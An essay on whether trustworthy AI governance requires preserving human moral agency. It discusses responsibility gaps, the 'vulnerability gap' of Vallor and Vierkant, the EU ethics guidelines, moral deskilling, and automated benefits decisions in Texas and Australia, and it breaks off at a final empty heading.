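# Does trustworthy AI governance require preserving human moral agency?

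## What moral agency, responsibility and trustworthy AI mean

Moral agency is the capacity to recognise moral reasons, act on them and answer to others for what one does. As organisations delegate more decisions to AI systems, philosophers and regulators have begun to ask whether people will keep that capacity, and whether an AI system can be trustworthy if using it gradually weakens that capacity. A benefits case from Texas illustrates these questions, although the software involved is simpler than most of what is now called AI.

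In December 2022, Robert Austin was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter. He could find no shelter that would admit them together, so he applied for food stamps, emergency cash and, for his daughter, Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. They qualified, but the state turned them down. Each time Austin phoned to ask why, he reached no one who could explain the decision or take responsibility for it. Reuben Steiger tells the story in an opinion piece for The Contrarian, *The Algorithm Said No*. He adds that legal-aid lawyers later traced the problem to the state's automated eligibility system, which the consulting firm Deloitte had built and which had wrongly rejected thousands of applicants. The National Health Law Program and two other advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act against Deloitte over the same system. Their *Complaint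 and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) alleges serious harm to the finances and health of hundreds of thousands of Medicaid enrollees. Both accounts come from critics of the system.

### Causing, being liable and answering

Who was responsible for what happened to Austin? The answer depends on which sense of the word one has in mind. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, adapt a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that keeps causing an outcome apart from being legally liable for it and from being morally responsible for it. (Hart's scheme also has a place for the duties that come with a job, such as a caseworker's duty to process a file.)

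Causing is the loosest of these relations. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it was needed for a set of conditions to be enough to bring about the outcome. In Austin's case, a faulty line of code, the programmer's act of writing it and Austin's own decision to apply would all pass the test. Causing an outcome does not by itself make someone blameworthy. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, give the example of a driver whose wheel comes off. She has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault, so she is blameless for the damage, even though her driving helped to cause it.

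Legal liability means being open to a legal sanction, such as a fine or an order to pay compensation. The law treats companies and public bodies as persons, so a court can find them liable. Porter and colleagues point out that no legal system treats an AI system as a person.

Answerability is the moral relation of owing a response to the people a decision has harmed or otherwise affected. The response may be an explanation, an apology, a remedy or a reform. Austin could not get one by telephone. A response may still be owed after a court has settled liability. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) imagine an autonomous vehicle that drives through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. The company might pay a fine, but they doubt that a fine without blame aimed at anyone in particular would satisfy the victims or restore public trust. A person can also owe someone an apology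 for a harm that would never come before a court.

Most philosophers say that an AI system cannot itself answer for what it does, though their reasons differ. Vallor and Vierkant say that a moral agent needs at least moral awareness, reflection, understanding, motivation, deliberation and judgement, and that today's machines do not meet this minimum. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. On either view, if anyone is to answer for what an AI system does, it has to be a person or an institution made up of people.

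### Knowledge, control and the responsibility gap

Philosophers have traditionally set two conditions for holding a person responsible. The person must have known the relevant facts about what they were doing, and must have had control over it, meaning they could decide freely among suitable alternatives.

Public agencies that use algorithms provide examples of each condition failing. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who successfully sued Arkansas over the algorithm that set disabled residents' hours of home care, found that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). In Australia, aged-care assessors lack control. They visit older people and enter answers into an algorithm called the Integrated Assessment Tool, which sorts those people into funding levels for care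 at home. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports the Ombudsman's finding that the law gives assessors no power to replace the result, even when they judge it clinically inappropriate. (The Ombudsman did not examine how often the results are wrong.) It would be strange to blame an assessor for a classification that she thought was mistaken and could not change.

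In these cases somebody else could have had the missing knowledge or control. Arkansas could have trained its staff, and Australia's parliament could give assessors an override. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a harder case, in which nobody has enough knowledge or control.

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias starts from the rule that the operator of an ordinary machine is responsible for what it does while it works as its maker specified, and the maker is responsible when it doesn't. The operating manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by describing what the machine will do. This applies even to a candle, though its manual is unwritten. A man who burns down his house with a properly working candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

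Sometimes no one is responsible under this rule. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. No one is at fault, and society bears the loss. Matthias accepts this as the normal way to treat an accident, but he worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

To show why, he changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself and learns from experience. After crossing a stretch of ground, it stores a picture of the terrain with an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it uses these records to choose its route. It falls into a hole again, but this time the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the learning method was suitable and correctly written, and that the choice that led to the fall was based on pictures the vehicle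 had collected on Mars, long after it left the programmer's control.

To show that the example is typical, Matthias goes through programming techniques and asks what the programmer gives up with each.

- With a conventional program, the programmer can inspect every statement. Any error is the programmer's own, and the programmer can find it and fix it.
- With a neural network, what the machine has learned sits in a large table of numerical weights that nobody can read off directly. The programmer can only feed it test cases and watch what comes out.
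- With reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, the machine may go on learning while in use. Mistakes are then part of how it works, and yesterday's tests may no longer describe today's machine.

A human supervisor would not solve the problem in the cases that interest him. One is a system for diagnosing lung cancer in rural areas where no senior pathologist is available. He remarks that nobody would need such a machine if an expert always came with it to check its work. Other systems work too fast, or handle too many variables, for a person to follow. He also thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, because simpler ones cannot do the work.

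The resulting argument, which Kneer and Christen set out in a general form, is short:

1. Self-learning, autonomous systems cannot be morally responsible for what they do.
2. In some situations no human being, whether programmer, user or owner, can justly be held morally responsible for it either.
3. So some harms will occur for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

A harm of this kind leaves a responsibility gap, meaning that an AI system caused the harm and it seems no one can fairly be held responsible. Most of the dispute is about the claim that no human is responsible. Critics reply that whoever deploys an unpredictable machine knew it was unpredictable and could have chosen not to use it. Matthias anticipated a similar objection in a footnote about self-adjusting lifts. He allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling them without proper warning, but treats that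 as separate from responsibility for what a lift does on a particular day. He also doubts that a safe alternative would always be available.

Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and later writers have divided the responsibility gap more finely. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) uses a classification with four kinds of gap. In the first, which was Matthias's concern, there may be nobody to blame. In the second, the people who work with a system may be unable to understand its behaviour and explain it to others. In the third, public officials may be unable to explain it to the public or to an oversight body. In the fourth, people may be unable to meet their obligations because they do not see what the technology requires of them. Austin's telephone calls fit the third kind.

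The Australian and Texas cases do not fit Matthias's derivation, because neither depends on a machine that rewrites its own behaviour in use. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* describes the Australian tool as a rules-based algorithm, and the Texas system applies policy that people have written out as code. If nobody could answer Austin, machine learning cannot be the explanation, and the most likely one is the organisation around the software.

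### Sociotechnical systems and many hands

A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and organisations that build, run and oversee it. For an automated car, Santoni de Sio and colleagues include drivers, policy makers and traffic regulations along with the hardware and software. For Austin's application, the system would include Deloitte's programmers, the officials who set the eligibility policy and the staff who answered the phone. Vallor and Vierkant use the idea to correct a common picture of autonomy. When a machine does a task without supervision, people are "out of the loop" of that task, but the system still depends on them to develop, maintain and regulate it. So when the machine cannot answer for a decision, the people in the system might still be able to. But Vallor and Vierkant think these people often stand in the wrong relation to the person affected,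 a problem they call the vulnerability gap.

Even when people are involved in a system, none of them may be clearly responsible for an outcome they produced together. This is the problem of many hands. Political theorists described it long before machine learning, and AI makes it worse by adding more contributors. State officials and Deloitte staff work together in private to turn policy into code for eligibility systems, according to a KFF Health News investigation in The Texas Tribune. When something goes wrong, it can be hard to know whose fault it is, and lawyers sometimes have to sue to find out. Similarly, Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the Australian tool, has described the finished system as a betrayal of what the group intended, HelloCare (2026) reports. The override that assessors had expected was gone by the time the programme started in November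 2025. Unlike in Matthias's examples, each contributor here may have fully understood and controlled their own part, but that part may be so small that punishing them for the whole result would look unjust.

### How "trustworthy AI" became a policy term

The European Union did much to make "trustworthy AI" a common term in policy. An independent expert group set up by the European Commission published draft ethics guidelines in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments on them, according to ERA Portal Austria's *AI Ethics Guidelines*. The final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* appeared on 8 April 2019. The Commission issued its own policy paper on building trust in "human-centric" AI the same day. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019) analyses both documents.

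On the group's definition, trustworthy AI has three components. It is lawful, meaning that it respects the laws and regulations that apply to it. It is ethical, meaning that it respects ethical principles and values. And it is robust, both technically and with regard to its social surroundings. Digital Watch's *EU High-Level Expert Group presents ethics guidelines for AI* lists the seven requirements that the group built on these components:

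1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

SCL's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the first requirement on the list, human agency and oversight, as meaning that AI systems should support human agency and fundamental rights, and should not reduce, limit or misguide human autonomy. Oversight means that a person has the job of monitoring a system and correcting or stopping it. Autonomy here mainly means that people can make their own choices. Moral agency also includes answering to others for those choices afterwards. The guidelines cover this under accountability, which requires mechanisms to ensure responsibility for AI systems and their outcomes, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's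 *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A public agency could satisfy that wording with a complaints office and an audit trail. It is less clear whether it would also have to keep its staff capable of moral judgement.

The guidelines came with a checklist for developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems in their own work), but had no legal force. Binding rules followed only with the EU's AI Act.

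### Three questions

Whether trustworthy AI governance requires preserving moral agency is three questions, and answering one does not determine the answers to the others.

**Does AI weaken moral agency?** This is largely a question of fact about what happens to people's judgement when they pass decisions to a machine, and whether the staff of an automated organisation can still answer for what it does. AI might also strengthen agency, for instance by pointing out considerations a tired caseworker would have missed.

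**Does human involvement matter if outcomes are good?** Suppose a better system had approved Austin's application within the hour, and no official had ever looked at it. He and his daughter would have had their benefits. Some people would say nothing important was missing. Others would object that a public agency should have someone who understands such decisions and can be held accountable for them, even when nothing goes wrong.

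A legislature can require an override, a right of appeal or a named official who signs each refusal. It is much harder to ensure by law that the official reads the file and exercises judgement before signing.

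## The argument that responsibility depends on mutual vulnerability

An official who reads a file carefully before signing it may still never hear from the person it concerns. Vallor and Vierkant think this distance is the more serious responsibility problem with AI, and that philosophers since Matthias have looked too hard at knowledge and control. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People often do not know why they act as they do, and they control their actions less than they suppose. It still makes sense to hold them responsible.
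2. So a lack of knowledge or control cannot be what is special about the problem AI creates.
3. What justifies holding people responsible, despite these limits, is that doing so helps them become better moral agents.
4. It works through emotions such as resentment, indignation and shame, and these can improve only someone who is exposed to them.
5. A machine cannot feel these emotions, and most of the people behind an AI system work where the anger of those it harms does not reach them.
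6. So when an AI system causes harm, there is often nobody whom the response could change.

The conclusion describes the vulnerability gap, in which nobody behind the system is both trusted by the person affected and exposed to that person's response. The vulnerability must be mutual. A patient is vulnerable to her doctor because a bad decision can disable her, and the doctor is vulnerable to the patient because her anger can bring shame and guilt, and perhaps end the doctor's career. The patient also owes the doctor some respect and should listen to the doctor's answer before deciding how to respond.

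### What people know about their own actions

Vallor and Vierkant support the opening premise with a large body of psychological research on influences that people do not notice, including stereotypes, hunger and tiredness. In one experiment, national flags led participants to vote for parties closer to the political centre. In another, words about helping others raised donations among socially oriented participants. People also tend to make up reasons when asked to explain a choice, without realising it.

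As Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge, researchers still dispute how well such findings replicate and how much they matter outside the laboratory. Even if every study held up, applying the findings to AI would take much more argument. If a flag shifts some votes, the voters still know that they are voting. A clinician who cannot say why she missed a disease still knew that she was making a diagnosis, and she could have ordered another test. The operator of Matthias's self-steering vehicle on Mars may have had no comparable chance to step in. AI might therefore cause more severe ignorance and lack of control than ordinary human failings usually do, and Vallor and Vierkant grant that it can make both worse.

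The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that people can be responsible without fully knowing or controlling what they do. This is enough for the rest of the argument, because it raises the question of what blame is for. If blame does not assume that a person fully knew and controlled what she was doing, it needs some other justification.

### Strawson on resentment

Arguments that responsibility depends on mutual vulnerability usually start with P. F. Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Philosophers were arguing about whether anyone could deserve blame if earlier causes fix everything people do. Strawson looked at what people feel in their ordinary dealings with each other. If a man treads on someone's hand, it may hurt just as much whether he did it by accident while trying to help or out of contempt, but the contempt causes a resentment that the accident does not. People care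 a great deal about others' attitudes towards them, and resentment expresses a demand for a degree of goodwill. Strawson called emotions such as resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, and people hold each other responsible through them.

Excuses such as "he didn't know" and "he was pushed" cancel resentment over a particular act, but the man who trod on the hand is still someone it would be reasonable to resent on another day. Other pleas, such as "he's only a child", change how people see him altogether, so that they take what Strawson called the objective attitude and think about how to manage, treat or train him. Strawson remarked that people can fight someone they regard this way, but cannot quarrel with him.

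Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, applies the distinction to AI. He argues that a machine, like a small child, is the wrong kind of thing to resent, and concludes that AI systems do not undermine people's practice of holding each other responsible. He allows that a bystander who sees a self-driving car hurt someone may still feel anger with no appropriate target. Vallor and Vierkant take this anger more seriously because each person involved may have a valid, ordinary excuse, such as not knowing or not having made the decision. The machine is exempt, so if everyone involved is excused, the injured party has nobody to whom they can address their demand for goodwill.

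Vallor and Vierkant would accept new ways of holding people responsible for AI only if these made people more responsible over time. This focus on results fits awkwardly with Strawson's view. Some philosophers defended blame and punishment on the ground that they keep behaviour in order. Strawson thought this defence left out something vital, since a society that blamed offenders purely to regulate them would be treating all of them as cases to manage. "Our practices do not merely exploit our natures, they express them," he wrote. He still accepted that people may have good reason to change or drop a practice that doesn't work. Despite Strawson's objection, McGeer (2014) reads his lecture as consequentialist, meaning that it judges practices at least partly by their results.

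### Moral agency as a skill

This standard comes from Manuel Vargas's *Building Better Beings* (2013), which proposes the agency cultivation model. On this model, a system of responsibility practices can be justified by how it supports people's agency. The system as a whole has to do good, so a single reproach that has no effect would not count against it.

Vargas also uses the term moral ecology for the social surroundings that sustain or weaken moral agency, including norms, roles and institutions. On this view, people's capacity to respond to moral reasons depends partly on these surroundings. The same caseworker might notice an unfair refusal in an office where colleagues discuss hard cases, but miss it in one that measures work by the number of files closed. If so, an employer can damage its employees' moral agency without doing anything to them directly.

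In a later article, *Constitutive Instrumentalism and the Fragility of Responsibility* (2021), Vargas adds that responsibility practices work partly through costly signals about who is fit to cooperate with. The injured party learns something from a sincere apology because the person making it gives up some pride and perhaps some legal safety. She learns very little from an automatic message of regret, which involves no such sacrifice. Vargas accepts that under some conditions these practices stop working normally and lose their usual moral force.

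In *Scaffolding Agency* (2018), Victoria McGeer explains why people would need such practices by contrasting skills with dispositions like the fragility of glass. Glass stays fragile if left alone, but a skill such as speaking a foreign language takes practice to acquire and keep. As Vallor and Vierkant put it, being responsible is more like being a competent mountain biker than like being lactose intolerant. Skills also need feedback. A target shooter can get it from the target, but McGeer argues that moral skill depends on feedback from other people, because what people owe each other is partly something they work out together and keep revising.

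Blame is one form this feedback takes. In McGeer's account of a successful exchange, one person resents what another has done and says so. The resentment calls for a reply, such as an explanation or an excuse. If the wrongdoer has neither, he admits that he ignored a reason he should have acted on, feels sorry, and commits to doing better. The injured person sees that he has understood and forgives him, and her forgiveness makes him more confident that he can keep his word. The exchange can also go well if he responds with anger. They then disagree about what he owed her, and at least one of them has something to learn.

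On this account, telling someone "you could have done otherwise" is mainly a way of encouraging them. McGeer calls the reactive attitudes proleptic, meaning that treating someone as able to respond to moral reasons helps to produce that ability. A person is a fit target of blame if they are open to its influence and hear it as a moral demand. *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited* (Jefferson, 2019) similarly defines a responsible agent as someone who can develop and maintain moral agency through being held responsible.

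Engineers can also use feedback to improve a machine. Vallor and Vierkant reply that this doesn't make the machine responsible, even if it comes to follow moral norms reliably, as Gogoshin has suggested it would. People who steered an asteroid away from the Earth wouldn't turn it into a moral agent, and any moral skill involved would be theirs.

Answering for harm does not always involve blame. Vallor and Vierkant imagine that someone borrows a friend's car and parks it safely, and a passing driver scrapes it. The borrower did nothing wrong, but she still owes her friend an account of what happened and help with the police report. Giving these is part of how she learns to look after what others entrust to her.

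### Three versions of a wrong diagnosis

The central example in Vallor and Vierkant's paper is a diagnostic error that leaves a patient permanently disabled. They tell the story in three versions.

In the clinician's version, a doctor looks at a patient's symptoms and laboratory results and diagnoses the wrong disease. Even afterwards, she doesn't know why she got it wrong. She and the patient still both know that she has to answer for the error, even if her answer is that nobody could have done better. The patient's pain at being let down may make her more discerning next time, or more willing to check her guesses with a colleague. This version separates responsibility from knowledge, because the doctor remains responsible for an error she cannot explain.

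In the remote evaluator's version, the patient uploads her results and an autonomous system sends back the diagnosis. A medical professional who has never met the patient occasionally checks a sample of the system's output, as part of a team that includes software engineers and data scientists. It isn't obvious why she should answer for the error rather than the person who built the model, and she may not think of it as her duty. Kiener's proposal that somebody could volunteer for responsibility would not settle who ought to. As in the clinician's version, nobody can explain the mistake, but here there is also no relationship, since the patient did not entrust herself to anyone on the team and none of them has to face her.

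Finally, suppose that the medic who receives the system's results also invented it, built it alone and is the only person who deploys it. She may understand the wrong diagnosis no better than the evaluator did, yet she seems clearly answerable to the patient. Since the machine is just as opaque as before, Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the problem in the evaluator's case came from the number of people involved, not from a lack of knowledge or control.

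Vallor and Vierkant's comparison is weaker than they suggest, because reducing the team to one person also gives that person more control. The inventor chose the design, and she also chose to use a system she could not fully predict on a real patient. Critics of Matthias say this second choice makes a deployer responsible. Someone who thinks responsibility depends on control can therefore accept Vallor and Vierkant's verdict on all three versions but reject their explanation. Robert Austin's case in Texas supports their view better, because the software there was not a learning machine.

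The evaluator's case also shows that "vulnerable" can mean either capable of being affected by moral feedback or actually exposed to it. A machine has no emotions for a patient's anger to affect. The evaluator does, and she would presumably be upset if she met the patient. On McGeer's account she is a good target for moral feedback, but she receives none. A hospital could easily introduce her to patients whom the system has harmed. Vallor and Vierkant would doubt that this was enough, since no individual on such a team has the standing to negotiate what should change in the whole system. If she met the patient but could change nothing, she would be in much the same position as the employee in their next example.

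### The desk agent and the disintegration of agency

A passenger whose flight has been cancelled goes to the airline's desk. A decade earlier, according to Vallor and Vierkant, the agent could have phoned operations and argued the passenger's case, or offered some choices. Now she often has nobody to call and knows little about the passenger's situation. She can look at a screen, confirm what the passenger has already read, and point to an app. The passenger is justifiably angry but knows it would be unfair to take it out on her.

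This agent is fully exposed to the passenger, who stands in front of her and can hurt her with what he says. But her exposure does no good, because however bad she feels, she has no power to act on it. Vallor and Vierkant regard this as a moral injury to her as well as a failure towards the passenger, since her job puts her in a situation that calls for moral agency and leaves her no way to exercise it.

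The example seems to conflict with the claim that control is irrelevant, because the agent lacks control. The best reply is probably that she lacks a different kind of control from the one Matthias had in mind. He asked whether anyone could have prevented the harm, while the passenger wants someone who can do something about it now. The borrower of the scraped car couldn't have prevented the damage either, but she could help her friend with the police. If so, closing the vulnerability gap requires authority as well as exposure. An airline that made its desk staff listen to more complaints without giving them the power to rebook anyone would make things worse.

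Vallor and Vierkant say that AI also causes what they call agency disintegration. Large organisations already divide an action among many people. With AI, an act whose steps were once each chosen by someone for a purpose breaks into fragments that no human purpose connects. In their example, a painter who wants a picture of a sad turkey riding a bicycle picks the technique, the materials and the perspective. Someone using an image generator types the request, chooses among the results and perhaps edits one. She knows what she asked for and controls what happens to the picture, but nobody made the many artistic decisions in between.

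They think that such gaps weaken moral emotions. They say an artist caught copying a colleague's work by hand would blush, while people who use image generators often seem indifferent when critics accuse them of profiting from other artists without crediting them. Their evidence is online conversations, but many of these users may simply disagree that they have taken anything. On McGeer's account, rejecting a complaint one thinks is mistaken is a legitimate part of a moral exchange, so a lack of shame does not show that moral agency has broken down.

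Disintegration can also build up as one automated step feeds the next. If the judges of an art contest let an algorithm narrow down the entries, they are still nominally responsible for choosing the winner, though they never saw most of the rejected work. Some of that work may itself have come from an image generator. A rejected artist who asked the judges why she lost might get no better answer than the airline passenger did.

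### Companies had the gap first

The desk agent's problem would be familiar to anyone who dealt with a large company before machine learning. Vallor and Vierkant concede this, calling the vulnerability gap a more complex example of a known failure in bureaucracies and corporations, and they expect the remedies to be similar. In their view, AI adds greater power and scale, along with the disintegration of agency.

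If a benefits office with no software can leave applicants with nobody to talk to, a rule that applied only to AI would miss much of the problem, and might encourage offices to go back to equally unresponsive paper processes. A more consistent rule would require institutions to provide a person who can answer whenever they make serious decisions about people, whatever tools they use. AI could still deserve special attention because it lets an institution make many more such decisions with fewer staff.

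The philosopher Mandi Astola proposes helping groups develop good character so that they are less likely to do wrong in future, which might let organisations improve without individual blame. Vallor and Vierkant object that a virtuous group needs a shared identity, whereas an AI system is usually the work of several organisations. A member of a heavily automated company, even a well-meaning one, may also have nothing to offer an injured person beyond a sincere "we are very sorry".

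But if the aim is better conduct, it isn't clear why anyone has to feel anything. A company that loses a lawsuit or its customers has a reason to change, and may change faster than a remorseful employee could. Vallor and Vierkant answer that moral address, in which one person puts a complaint to another and each is open to the other's reaction, is valuable for more than its effect on behaviour. They say that people form their moral identity through it, that social trust depends on it, and that it supports care and solidarity. This is a bigger claim than the one about conduct, and they say little to defend it. Much of the case for preserving human moral agency depends on this claim, because otherwise better fines and incentives could be enough.

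### Who gets blamed

The argument treats reactive attitudes as useful feedback. But they can only teach the right lesson if they are directed at the right people, and there is good reason to think they often aren't.

Argetsinger and Vargas (2022), in *What's the Relationship Between the Theory and Practice of Moral Responsibility?*, review psychological research on how people assign blame. Stereotypes shape first impressions, which strongly influence blame and are hard to change. People's judgements about how much someone caused or controlled an outcome also depend on whether they like that person, what mood they are in and how bad the outcome was. In a fictional example, Tara reads a headline about a repeat felon charged with a shooting and wants him locked up for good. She begins to have doubts when she reads on and learns that a notoriously racist district attorney brought the case behind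 his earlier convictions, but she could just as easily have stopped at the headline. Argetsinger and Vargas think that ordinary blame works tolerably well in general, but that such influences help explain many of its injustices.

A patient's anger at a clinician may therefore depend on the clinician's accent or on how bad the outcome was, as well as on how careful the clinician had been. Vallor and Vierkant allow for such cases by saying that reactions improve people when those reactions are morally appropriate and neither exaggerated nor misdirected. This condition is sensible, and it means that exposure to angry people is not good in itself.

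Social power makes the problem worse. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, report the philosopher Kate Manne's argument that reactive attitudes often follow imbalances of power, and keep vulnerable groups subordinate instead of responding to wrongs. They also describe an experiment in which men preferred apologetic voice assistants with female voices to those with male voices. Stedtler and Leventi fear that people who get used to apologies from female-sounding machines will come to expect more apologies from women.

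On Strawson's theory, people tend to suspend blame when they regard someone as less than fully rational. Michelle Ciurria replies that members of marginalised groups tend to be seen as less rational, yet are treated as more blameworthy, according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of her book. The essays in *Social Dimensions of Moral Responsibility* make the related complaint that recent theories treat responsibility as an exchange between people with equal power.

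"Mutual vulnerability" is open to this complaint, but the complaint also lends it some support. The airline's passengers shout at the desk agent and never meet the executives who bought the software. Critics of blame and Vallor and Vierkant could agree that exposure is badly distributed. They would disagree about the remedy if an airline tried to restore responsibility by putting more junior staff in front of angry customers. Even if the desk agent has made a mistake, it would be hard to say how far her situation excuses it. Vargas (2018), in *The Social Constitution of Agency and Responsibility*, describes a similar puzzle about people living under oppression. It seems callous to ignore their circumstances and disrespectful to treat them as never responsible. Strawson knew that the reactive attitudes had an unsavory side and called them "a prime realm of self-deception", but he thought it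 an overreaction to give up on them for that reason.

### Whether blame makes people better

The argument also depends on a prediction about how blame affects the people who receive it. A clinician who faces an injured patient may become more careful, but she may also hide her next mistake, order needless tests to protect herself, or avoid difficult patients. Vallor and Vierkant say only that the patient's reaction may improve her judgement, and they offer no measurements of how often it does. McGeer describes the exchange of blame, remorse and forgiveness in her account as an ideal type. Since the case for blame here rests on its results, evidence that blame mostly makes people defensive would seriously weaken that case.

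It would help to separate the clinician's risk of losing her income and professional standing from her experience of hearing another human being describe what her error has done. Fear of losing her job gives her a reason to avoid blame, which she could do by covering up errors as well as by practising better medicine. Hearing the patient out gives her a reason to avoid harming people. McGeer's theory depends far more on her hearing from the patient than on her fear of penalties. Vallor and Vierkant count both as part of the clinician's vulnerability, which makes their argument harder to test than it need be. It would be stronger if they dropped the claim that fear of penalties improves people and kept the claim that meeting those one has harmed does.

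Some responses to harm don't require blame. Tollon repeats Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but people would expect him to feel remorse and perhaps to apologise to the family or try to console them. Similarly, a hospital could arrange for the people who run a diagnostic system to meet patients it has failed, while promising that nobody who had acted in good faith would lose their job. The hospital could find out whether such meetings change how the staff work.

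Some critics also think the agency cultivation model is unfair, because it has trouble explaining why a particular person deserves blame, and because blaming her to produce good effects amounts to using her. McGeer responds by asking whether the wrongdoer deserves the feedback he needs to become better, rather than whether he deserves to suffer for a past act. She thinks that withholding this feedback fails to respect him as a person. Her answer works well for a careless colleague but is less convincing for the desk agent, who could reasonably say she would rather do without the feedback.

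### Agents that do the whole job

One factual assumption in the paper is out of date. Vallor and Vierkant wrote in 2024 that AI systems rarely automated whole jobs or processes, because they lacked sentience and common-sense reasoning. They said organisations were instead using AI for particular steps within a larger human role, and that each automated step opened a new vulnerability gap. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

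Suppose an airline uses an AI agent to handle everything that follows a flight cancellation, including rebooking passengers, finding their bags, deciding on compensation and replying to complaints. The desk agent no longer suffers moral injury because her job is gone, and most passengers might get home sooner. But a passenger whom the system treats badly now has no human to talk to, not even a powerless one. The vulnerability gap can therefore exist under full automation, and in this case it is wider than when the desk agent was there.

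In other cases, handing over a whole task could make it easier to see who should answer for mistakes. If the owner of a small travel firm lets an agent handle every booking, her customers know whom to call when a booking goes wrong. She is like the inventor who was the only person behind her machine. She may not understand what the agent did, but she chose to use it, her customers trusted her, and she can put things right. An airline using the same agent would still have software suppliers, contractors and several departments between the passenger and anyone with authority.

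Vulnerability gaps depend more on whether a person with authority answers for the agent, and whether those affected can reach that person, than on how many steps are automated. The idea of agency disintegration also needs some revision. When an agent carries out a whole task, its steps may fit together well. The break is between the person who set the goal and the means the agent chose, which that person may never look at. Someone who keeps answering for such work may gradually lose the practical knowledge needed to answer well, and customers might not notice for a long time.

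Vallor and Vierkant say they offer a precise diagnosis of the gap but only "incomplete indications of the shape of a solution". They endorse efforts to make AI systems and the people in them more answerable, including Tigard's idea that machines might give limited explanations of their own, but they think an exchange of information leaves out the emotions that make people change. In their view, any solution would have to keep meaningful, two-way moral address available to people who live with AI. The Centre for Technomoral Futures' *The Vulnerability Gap* describes a doctoral project by Harry Weir-McAndrew at the University of Edinburgh, which Vallor and Vierkant are now supervising. The project is due to run until August 2028 and aims, among other things, to produce practical recommendations for policymakers and industry.

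## The arguments from moral skill and human dignity

The owner of a small travel firm who lets an AI agent handle every booking may get worse at judging what she owes her customers, even though they can always reach her. Shannon Vallor described this danger about a decade before she and Vierkant wrote about vulnerability. A separate argument is that someone whose life a decision will change is entitled to have a human make it, however good the machine is. Neither argument depends on blame making people better.

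### Moral skill and practice

Green's *Artificial Intelligence Decision Making and Moral Deskilling* defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) developed the idea for soldiers, starting from Aristotle's account of virtue.

A virtue, such as honesty, is a settled character trait that people acquire by repetition. At first, learners tell the truth because someone honest guides them. With practice they see for themselves why honesty matters, and eventually they can judge whom to tell, when, and how much. Aristotle called this judgement practical wisdom. Vallor distinguishes moral skill from virtue, because someone can know how to act well and still do it unreliably, or only to impress a superior. But nobody can be virtuous without the skill, however good their intentions. So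 if machines take over the occasions for practice, they put virtue at risk as well as skill.

Vallor argues that losing soldiers' moral skills would matter even if machines fought more carefully than soldiers did. Her reasons are partly practical. Virtues such as courage and compassion restrain soldiers from harming civilians, help them return to ordinary life, and leave enough trust between enemies for a real peace. She also thinks moral skills are valuable in themselves, and compares them with handicrafts. Many people would find it sad if nobody could make beautiful objects by hand any more, even if factories made plenty of them, and she thinks losing moral skill would be far worse. The comparison probably won't persuade someone who wouldn't mind losing handicrafts. The practical argument is stronger, because people need moral skill to supervise the machines and to deal with many situations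 that no machine handles for them.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe an operator supervising a security system that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. Almost anyone could catch that error, but it takes more experience to see that a man who is a lawful target should still be left alone. Vallor thinks deskilling remains a significant risk even when a person monitors an autonomous weapon and can stop it. One likely reason is that watching decisions gives less practice than making them.

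Wood and Rebera also argue that machines cannot match practical judgement, because nobody can write it down as rules. If it could be written down, they say, engineers would probably have coded it already. This is a weak argument, since neural networks learn many things that nobody has written down. But the argument from skill does not depend on it, because an officer who handed his decisions to a machine with better judgement than his own would still lose practice.

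Vallor says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question that depends on how they use it, and recalls that people in the 1920s feared the telephone would ruin everyone's capacity for moral interaction. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, is more confident, and predicts that autonomous weapons will make soldiers slack off and eventually lose their military ethics. Hovd, in *Tools of war and virtue*, responds to Vallor by looking at the structure of military institutions as a source of deskilling. Like the vulnerability gap, then, deskilling does not require AI, since a caseworker who has to follow a rigid paper checklist also gets very little moral practice.

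Vallor's book *The AI Mirror* (2024) takes its title from a comparison between mirrors and AI systems trained on records of what people have said and done. On her website, Vallor writes that the AI technologies now dominating the headlines tend only to amplify and reinforce existing patterns. If so, moral deskilling could make unfair rules harder to correct, as well as lowering the quality of individual decisions. People who decide cases sometimes notice that a rule everyone has followed for years is unfair. A system trained on those decisions will tend to keep applying the rule, and there may be nobody left with enough experience of the cases to object.

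### From a thousand decisions a year to fifty

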